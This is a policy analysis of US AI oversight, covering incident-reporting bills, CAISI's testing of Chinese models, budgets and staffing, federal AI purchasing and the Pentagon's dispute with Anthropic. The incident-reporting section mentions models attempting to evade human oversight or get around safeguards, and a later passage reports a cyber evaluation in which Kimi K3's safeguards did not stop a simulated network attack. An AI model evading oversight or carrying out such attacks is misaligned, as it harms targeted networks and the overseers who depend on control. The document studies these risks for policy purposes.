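In aviation, individual pilots and mechanics can report without asking their employers. The main AI bills put the duty to report on companies, so an engineer who disagrees with a decision not to report has fewer options. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. That claim is slightly too strong, since an employee could report an incident through the public channel. But the June draft included protection from retaliation, according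 to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), and the sponsors' summary of the bill mentions none. A separate whistleblower bill from Representative Obernolte has been in committee since May 2025. Restoring the earlier protection would be one of the easiest ways to improve the FRONTIER Act.

### Too many reports

A broad definition of an incident could overwhelm an agency with reports. Moran's bill covers any behavior "expressing that the model is attempting to" evade human oversight or get around safeguards, subject to the exception for tests. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day and one in 100,000 shows such behavior. The company would file ten reports a day, or 3,650 a year, each with a detailed description. Most would be nearly identical, and the few serious cases would be easy to miss.

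Raising the threshold would reduce the number of reports, but it would also hide how often small failures happen, which can be useful to know, especially if the rate rises sharply with a new model. Officials could instead require a prompt individual report when an agent acts on an outside system without permission, and a quarterly count of attempts that stayed inside the company. The FRONTIER Act already has a quarterly schedule for large developers' summaries of the risks from internal use, so the counts could go in those summaries.

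### Liability and candor

A company may hide an incident if reporting it would lead to lawsuits or sanctions. Suppose these would cost the company R, and a hidden incident has probability q of coming out anyway, in which case the company pays R plus a fine F for hiding it. A company that considered only these costs would report when R is less than q × (R + F), so the fine must be larger than R × (1 − q) / q.

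If R is $50 million and q is 20%, the fine has to exceed $200 million. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day for one continuing violation, that would take more than 200 days. If legal protection reduced R to $5 million, the fine would only have to exceed $20 million, which would take just over 20 days. These figures are illustrative, but they show that legal protection can have the same effect as a much larger penalty.

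Moran's bill offers the most protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that sent it, and no government could use the information to regulate or punish that company. Officials could still use the information to prevent a threat to security or public safety, or to enforce the reporting duty itself. A victim could also sue using information from another source, as Hugging Face could with its own records.

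This probably goes too far in one respect. If a report revealed a flaw that several developers shared, the Commerce Department might be unable to use the report to write a rule that covered the company that filed it. A narrower clause could keep reports out of court and protect companies that report promptly, while still letting officials write general rules. It should also not protect a company that caused the incident deliberately or kept using a model it knew to be dangerous.

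The Kill Switch Act gives companies less reason to be candid. Homeland Security could use a company's report when deciding whether to order a shutdown, and voluntary disclosure of a violation would be only one of several factors in setting a fine. Officials may well need that power after a serious incident, but it fits poorly with near-miss reporting, which is meant to reveal problems while they are still small.

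### Leaks and public disclosure

An incident report may describe a security hole that nobody has fixed yet. Both of Moran's bills would exempt reports from public records laws, and the FRONTIER Act would limit access to staff who need the information. But people outside the agency would also see the reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours in urgent cases, and the FRONTIER Act would let any state attorney general ask to receive the reports. Both bills could reduce the risk of a leak by sending these officials a summary and keeping the technical details at the agency until the victim has fixed the hole.

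Keeping incidents secret also has drawbacks. Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said of the Hugging Face breach that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But the bill would keep individual reports confidential. The under secretary would send aggregated, anonymized information to Congress and the president once a year, starting by January 2028. Customers and researchers would learn more from a short public account of each serious incident, published after a fixed delay, that names the company but omits the method of attack.

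### What the administration is considering

On 17 October Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, said that setting up an incident reporting process was a central priority. He used the visa applications to explain why the force was considering mandatory reporting, MeriTalk reported. Mandatory reporting would go beyond the September accord, which requires no reporting of incidents to a federal agency. Clayton also said that officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organizations repair their systems and to prevent a repeat.

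Clayton wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", and says that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. He also wants "candid and comprehensive" conversations with developers without holding back their work. These aims conflict, because a company will be careful about what it tells an agency that can punish it. In aviation, NASA collects reports of mistakes and a different agency enforces the rules. CAISI could collect reports of near misses in the same way, provided the White House did not interfere with it, while Commerce or Homeland Security handled serious incidents.

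The force's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. Requiring every frontier developer to report incidents would probably take a new statute or the disputed power to gather information under the Defense Production Act. The administration could act sooner by writing incident reporting into federal contracts, or by asking the companies that signed the accord to add it to their commitments.

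## Measuring AI progress independently, and the staff and money it takes

Company reports, pre-release tests and incident reports all depend partly on what developers share. But officials can also measure a lot themselves, as Whittlestone and Clark urged in 2021. Officials can test any model they can buy or download, estimate how many AI chips and data centers exist, and ask businesses how they use AI. Measuring how much AI is speeding up AI research is much harder, because most of that work happens inside the companies.

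### Testing Chinese models

Some of CAISI's most detailed public work concerns Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best publicly released American models (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results had put the gap at about two months.

CAISI ran the model on cloud-based chips, so it did not need DeepSeek's cooperation. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It also chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look bad. There were nine, including these five:

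| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (programming, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek's hacking score is an estimate from a subset of the tasks. The model did nearly as well as its rivals in science and mathematics but much worse on the two private benchmarks. Its training data may have included the public questions, or the science and mathematics tests may have become too easy to distinguish between strong models.

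To combine the scores, CAISI used a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 13 times DeepSeek V4's. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI estimated the eight-month lag by drawing a trend line for each country's best models and comparing when the two lines reached the same level.

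A single ability score hides differences between skills. DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics but trailed it by 16 points in programming. The eight-month lag also covers only released models. Anthropic was withholding Mythos at the time, so the American lead may have been longer, although Chinese labs could have had unreleased models too.

Cost affects how widely people use a model. In an earlier evaluation of three DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. But DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them. American companies therefore now have more reason to use Chinese models, even though those models are still behind.

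CAISI also looks for political bias. It measured how often the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking gave answers that matched Chinese Communist Party talking points in four languages. An agency deciding which models to buy might care more about that than about a small difference in mathematics scores.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. On 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave defenders a few days' warning of what Kimi K3 could do. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result was for a model to run code of its own choosing. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best models did it for an average of 20 flaws.

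The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models succeeded six and seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders. The overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability is quite uncertain because it rested on the browser test alone.

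The administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing model reviews in June, but given this assessment, the halt apparently did not cover every foreign model.

### Counting chips and business users

Training a frontier model takes large buildings and a lot of electricity, so officials can estimate computing capacity from satellite images, power permits and chip sales. For example, a data center that draws 100 megawatts could run about 70,000 chips if each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, needs 1.4 kilowatts. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks.

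The estimate gives a rough upper limit on what someone could train there in that time, but it does not show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. For the United States, officials would need figures from private owners. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, put the US share of the world's computing power at 74.4%. Private companies owned almost 94% of that.

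Surveys can show how far AI has spread through the economy. The Census Bureau already asks a large sample of businesses whether they use it. But a firm where one accountant uses a chatbot and a firm where AI agents handle most customer service would both answer yes. Officials would learn more by asking how many hours of work AI does, although many firms would have to guess.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

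If AI does much of the work of building its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, progress could become too fast for officials to follow. The best-known figures on AI's share of this work come from AI companies. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its software in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude led.

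OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement relied on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

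These figures do not show how much faster research is going. If AI does a share a of the original work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is:

Speed-up = 1 / (1 − a + a/k)

Suppose writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The researcher works only about 1.6 times as fast overall, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Similarly, if the 26% of work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the time and now took none, Anthropic would work at most 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because this calculation leaves out experiments that nobody would have had time to run without AI. It could also be smaller if researchers spend more time checking results or waiting for chips.

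Outside evidence gives some reason for caution. For two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave unpublished research questions to agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a speed-up, but they suggest that agents can write the code for a research project without producing sound research.

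People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet afterward believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown finding is out of date. The error in judgment still matters, because a lab's staff could easily make the same error when surveyed.

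### OpenAI's proposal for CAISI

On 2 June OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law that would task CAISI with measuring this speed-up. Khan (2026) went through it provision by provision in a critique with the same title, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

Under the blueprint, CAISI would work with developers, academics, national security agencies and foreign partners to develop ways to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. Companies would share their own measurements, and assessors certified by CAISI would check them periodically. CAISI would pass the findings to policymakers so they could judge whether safeguards were keeping up.

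Khan objects that no agreed measure exists yet. Developers would supply the data and help design the measure, so they could influence what officials regard as dangerous. She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to keep the final say, publish its methods and have outsiders validate them. She also thinks government staff could do the assessments directly because there are only about five frontier labs, and that this might be faster than building a new industry of private assessors.

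CAISI could start with a secret set of research problems and test each new model on them with the same amount of time and computing power. That would show whether models were getting better at research, but not how much they were speeding up a particular company's work. To measure the speedup, CAISI would need the company's records, or a trial in which researchers did similar tasks with and without the newest model. The government cannot make this second measurement without the companies' cooperation.

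### CAISI's money and legal status

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 total at about $15 million, counting half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. MeriTalk reported that Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA for the next fiscal year. CISA has a much broader job, but CAISI's budget is very small even for a small federal office.

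Britain spends far more on its institute than the US spends on CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, while Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. The two ratios use different figures for CAISI, but both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

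The difference seems to show in the results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The evidence is imperfect because CAISI may have reported classified findings that the companies could not publish. Still, the British government may know more about some American models than the US government does, even though Britain has few frontier developers of its own.

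No statute establishes CAISI or defines its duties, so a commerce secretary could reorganize or close it without asking Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), would authorize $20 million a year.

Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, the amount in the draft Great American AI Act. FedScoop reported that he offered an amendment to raise the figure but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer adds that House rules capped the amount at $20 million. An authorization also provides no money until appropriators fund it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills that came out of the draft had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December.

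At an illustrative cost of $400,000 per expert, including benefits and overhead, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing. With $100 million, it could employ 125 and have half the money left. Khan expects experts and classified computing environments to be the main costs, because running a model through tests is much cheaper than training one. She warns that a new institution could do badly if it had to develop measurements, set standards, certify assessors and coordinate agencies all at once. Congress could reduce that risk by raising the budget in stages, starting with the tests CAISI already runs.

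### What the money should make possible

Egan and colleagues divide the government's task into three capacities. Situational awareness means detecting new AI abilities and risks and understanding what they mean for the country. Policy agility means changing rules quickly when the evidence changes. Incident response means containing the damage when something goes wrong. They present these as an alternative to heavy regulation, and warn that an AI disaster could set the industry back as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power.

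To keep the government aware of AI developments, they would fund CAISI properly, make it the lead agency on AI risks and protect whistleblowers. They would also have officials plan mandatory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary system proved inadequate.

To make the government more agile, they want a standing group of agencies, led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council, to prepare responses to likely emergencies. The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 shows why such preparation is needed. Officials acted quickly, but according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, and CAISI's technical findings seem to have had little influence. With a plan agreed in advance, officials might have known whose evidence to consult and which restriction suited each danger.

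Agencies, companies and outside experts would practice together for incidents and review what happened afterward. A bill since introduced in Congress, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI (ExecutiveGov, *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). The board could not regulate anyone, and its findings would not expose anyone to civil or criminal liability, which should make companies more willing to talk to it.

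### Commerce or the intelligence agencies?

The CNAS plan would have a civilian body lead, but the administration has moved toward giving that role to the intelligence agencies. The June order lets the director of the NSA decide which models to cover, and the director of national intelligence leads the Super Intelligence Force. That force is also supposed to deal with consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*), which is unusual work for an intelligence director.

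The intelligence agencies have secure computers, cleared staff and knowledge of foreign attacks that CAISI lacks. Their leaders also have regular access to the president, while nobody in government or industry has to act on CAISI's findings. If a test reveals an urgent military danger, an intelligence agency is probably better placed to get a quick response.

But an intelligence agency can publish much less, so companies, state officials and voters would have to take its word. The NSA also has a conflict of interest because it breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones. It might want to keep a new method of attack for its own use. It reportedly kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. In 2017, hackers used a leaked NSA tool that exploited the flaw to carry out the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.

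CAISI can publish its methods and work openly with universities and foreign institutes, as it did on Kimi K3. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth, and that goal may conflict with reporting that a profitable product is dangerous. The department also imposes export controls, which may make companies wary of telling CAISI about weaknesses.

Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department. Obernolte's bill calls for a study of moving it out of NIST. The Energy Department is the strongest of these alternatives because it has supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets. But a move would take time and might drive away staff who chose to work at a scientific agency.

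CAISI should probably handle general measurement, with the NSA and the Energy Department testing what only they can judge. Khan cautions that agencies do not yet have usable clearances and data-sharing arrangements for joint testing, and that creating them may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

### Can the government hire and keep the people?

Most federal salaries are capped at around $200,000, while a frontier lab can pay an experienced researcher several times that, often with shares in the company. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants talented people to join the government for limited "tours of duty". Under that arrangement, they would give up the higher pay for only a few years.

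OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI hiring powers like those Congress created for its semiconductor program. Khan thinks these would speed up hiring but not close the pay gap. A bill called the BRIDGE AI Act would have CISA test a program to bring in specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies. Agencies can also develop some skills by having their own staff use AI.

Still, government can attract good people. Transformer reported in the summer that CAISI was widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. The British institute has hired a much larger staff, also on a government budget. Some experts evidently accept lower pay in exchange for access to unreleased models and a chance to influence policy.

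Keeping a director has been harder. In April the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he took charge of CAISI, when it realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The head of NIST then became acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

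A former Anthropic employee may have a conflict of interest when judging Anthropic or its rivals. Officials could keep that person out of decisions about the company and limit how soon staff can return to a lab. Excluding everyone who has worked at a lab would rule out many of the people who know how frontier models work. Higher salaries would also do less to attract the rest if they thought they could lose their jobs over a political dispute with a former employer.

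## Government use of AI

Presidents Trump and Biden both wanted federal agencies to use AI, though they disagreed about regulating its developers. In 2020 the first Trump administration told agencies to list their uses of AI and experiment with it. Biden added risk assessments and a hiring drive in an order that also required developers to report on their largest models. Trump revoked that order in 2025 but kept agencies' chief AI officers, the lists of uses and the purchasing reforms, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The argument for adoption therefore seems fairly independent of views on regulation, although successive administrations could all be wrong about it.

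### Four reasons to adopt

The strongest reason is network defense, which every government needs whatever its policy on regulation. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes recent attacks. In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack that broke into devices with stolen passwords. In June, investigators found that attackers had used several AI agents to test malicious code against security products. Defenders can use similar models to search source code for flaws and sift through network traffic. There is better evidence on what attackers gain from AI than on how much it improves defense. The devices in the February attack had weak passwords and no second login check, which an agency can fix without AI.

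A second reason for agencies to use AI is that they have to keep pace with the people and companies they oversee. Anyone can now generate thousands of comments on a proposed rule at little cost, and an agency that reads them all by hand will fall behind. GAO has a tool that groups such comments by theme, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2026). A hands-off government arguably needs AI more than an active one does, because it relies on tax examiners, prosecutors and the FTC to catch wrongdoing under existing law. An active government would need AI to read developers' logs and audit reports. This reasoning is sensible, but there is little measurement to support it.

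Officials also hope their staff will learn a technology's limits by using it. Anil Chaudhry, an AI adviser at the Transportation Department, urged career employees to take "a little educated risk" with AI, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. If they do learn something useful, it would help a hands-off government buy better products and an active one write better rules.

The last reason is to serve the public at lower cost. It appeals both to people who want a smaller government and to people who want a more helpful one. But it holds only if AI saves work without making the service worse, and there is little evidence that it does.

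### Cyber defense under the June order

Section 2 of the June 2026 order gave agencies specific defensive tasks. Most were due within 30 days, by 2 July. The Pentagon had to prioritize defending its own systems. CISA had to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and help state governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. OMB had to look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws. The federal personnel office had until 1 August to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

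The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. Models like Mythos can find software flaws faster than people can fix them, and several organizations may scan the same program and report the same flaw. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm that each flaw is real, and decide which to fix first.

Companies join voluntarily and have some reason to hesitate. Latham & Watkins points out that the order does not settle whether the information they submit is exempt from public records requests, or whether regulators could later use it against them. A bank that found a security flaw in its systems might prefer to fix it without reporting it. Companies would probably submit more information if it were protected by a clause like those in the incident reporting bills.

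Section 2 fits a light-touch policy because it binds agencies and requires nothing of developers. Officials may offer hospitals and utilities access to covered frontier models "where appropriate", but only if a developer has agreed to share the model.

### The rules on use and purchasing

Two OMB memoranda from April 2025 govern AI at most civilian agencies. One of them, M-25-21, covers the use of AI. It requires an annual public inventory and sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that is the main basis for a decision that seriously affects people. An agency must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or safely stop using the system, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026).

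M-25-22, which covers purchasing, directs agencies to write contracts that let them move their data and models to another supplier. It also bars suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's explicit consent. A later memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, put the administration's ideological neutrality rule into contracts for language models.

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates prices for everyone through a program called OneGov. Developers at first charged almost nothing. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people. The prices then changed, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* and FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* report:

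| Company | Introductory price | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency, until 30 September 2026 | 50% off usage-based prices until the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1, until 31 October 2026 | 40% off usage-based prices |
| Google | $0.47 per agency, until 15 November 2026 | Nothing announced by late October |

Usage-based prices are hard to budget for. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees who each use 200,000 tokens a day, 250 days a year, at $2.50 per million tokens. The agency would pay $1.25 million a year. If 5% of the employees start running AI agents that use 50 times as many tokens, the bill rises to about $4.3 million, and those 500 people account for almost three-quarters of it.

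GSA also runs USAi, a shared platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models. It was free until September, when GSA began to charge, as Will (2026), in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, reported. In return, GSA handles the purchasing and testing for its customers, according to Bracken (2026), in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*

GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects the end of the introductory deals to slow federal use of AI over the next eight to ten months (ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*). The slowdown could be useful if agencies drop the tools that were worth having only at the introductory price of a dollar, but some agencies may now find those tools hard to give up. M-25-22 protects an agency's right to take its data elsewhere, but it can do little about employees'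 reliance on a familiar tool. Thomas suggests that agencies host open models themselves, although many of these come from foreign companies and the government restricts their use.

The Pentagon has its own AI platform, GenAI.mil. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, according to The Ritz Herald's *War Department Adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil Platform* (2026). The platform can handle sensitive but unclassified information. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to use it daily, and by July 2026 it had nearly 1.7 million users, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). Having three suppliers reduces the department's dependence on any one of them. But Grok's version lets staff save "reusable playbooks" and ChatGPT's lets them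 build custom chatbots, and an office that stores its working methods in these tools will find it harder to switch suppliers.

Pentagon officials have also encouraged staff to use GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). These reports are one of the main ways Congress oversees the military, so a mistake that no one at the Pentagon catches could mislead lawmakers. However, Congress requires a great many of them, and some probably get few readers.

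### How much AI agencies use

The latest civilian inventory of AI uses, which OMB published on 14 April 2026, covers 2025. It lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). GAO has made separate counts for 11 agencies in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) and for the Pentagon in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026).

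| Count | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OMB's civilian inventory | 2,133 (2024) | 3,611 (2025) |
| GAO, 11 agencies, all AI | 571 (2023) | 1,110 (2024) |
| GAO, 11 agencies, generative AI | 32 (2023) | 282 (2024) |
| Defense Department | – | 378 (February 2026) |

News reports disagree about how fast the civilian total grew. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the growth at 105%, because it used a 2024 count of 1,757 that was apparently earlier and less complete. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives a 2024 total of 2,133, which implies growth of 69%.

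Even the 69% increase overstates the real growth. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because the agency began including research projects it had previously left out, it told FedScoop in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA in either year, the total grew by about 51%.

The number of uses an agency reports is a poor guide to how much AI it uses. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report ordinary commercial products separately and in less detail. A small research tool therefore gets its own entry, while a chatbot for 10,000 people may not. More than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a chatbot to at least that many employees. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the civilian inventory. According to Brookings, the inventory also leaves out AI used by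 the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office Trump set up in 2025.

### Does it save work or money?

GSA claims that OneGov has saved more than $1.8 billion, about $1.6 billion of it on AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026). In September the AI figure was $1.4 billion for about 3.5 million employees, or $400 per employee. The AI figure seems to measure discounts rather than work saved, so it would be the same even if nobody used the products. A discount also saves an agency nothing if it would never have paid full price.

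Studies of government work are a better guide, though many rely on self-reports. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial had no randomly chosen comparison group. Britain's business department found no robust evidence that time savings in its own Copilot pilot from the same period had made the department more productive. Employees may misjudge the time they save, as the programmers in METR's trial did, or they may spend the saved time on less important work.

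Federal agencies are well placed to produce better evidence, because many process large numbers of similar claims. The Department of Veterans Affairs could give an AI tool to randomly chosen offices and compare how many claims each office finished, how many decisions it got wrong and how long veterans waited. Until agencies publish trials like this, the cost argument supports experimenting but only weakly supports telling every employee to use AI daily.

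### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

According to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using the company's Claude model in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, then insisted that September on having it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. According to GAO, a new Pentagon strategy in January 2026 described responsible AI as using models free of company limits on lawful military work. By then the Pentagon had used Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Wall Street Journal reports cited by Brookings.

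On 4 March Hegseth sent Anthropic two notices, each under a different law, labeling it a supply-chain risk. The department could have just ended its contract and bought another model, but the label also stopped defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one as unconstitutional retaliation. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing the government. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one.

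The appeals court majority held that a supplier's motive does not matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law "hinges on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would not do work the contract allowed. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa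 Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case and that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending on 20 November, and the label stays in force in the meantime. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

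The military has a real concern, since a commander cannot depend on a tool that might refuse an order during an operation. But buying from another supplier would meet that concern. A contractor that uses Claude to write payroll software is not relying on it in battle, so reliability is a weak explanation for barring contractors too. The majority's reasoning would also apply to the other leading developers, since they all train their models to refuse some requests and can all send updates.

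In late October, while the administration was defending the label in court, GSA expanded its deal to sell Claude to the rest of the government. An agency that wants to use Claude now has to consider whether its work involves a Pentagon contract, and a software company that sells to both the Pentagon and other agencies may decide that Claude isn't worth the trouble. The dispute shows that the Pentagon and Claude's maker depended on each other. The Pentagon had come to rely on a product whose maker could restrict its use, and it could in turn shut that company out of a whole industry.

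The government's position as a customer is a bigger problem when it also judges the product's safety. The NSA's director decides which models the June order's voluntary testing covers, and the NSA belongs to the department that labeled Anthropic a risk. A developer could fear that what it tells the testers will affect its sales, or that a contract dispute will influence its tests. Officials could also favor a product the government already uses. OpenAI says more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT, so an official who announces a serious flaw in it may embarrass colleagues who told everyone to use it. Keeping CAISI's testers apart from the people who negotiate contracts would reduce both risks.

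### Errors, privacy and executive power

An automated system can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state reviewed more than 22,000 of the cases and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. That system was much simpler than today's models, but the same thing could happen with any tool that officials trust too readily.

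People make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is between error rates with and without AI. Few agencies publish either. The safeguards for high-impact AI should help, but Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses that agencies had deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information. For example, the Internal Revenue Service's inspector general examined five high-impact systems that help select work for the agency, and found that two had no documented impact assessment and four had no record of data quality testing. The agency agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline.

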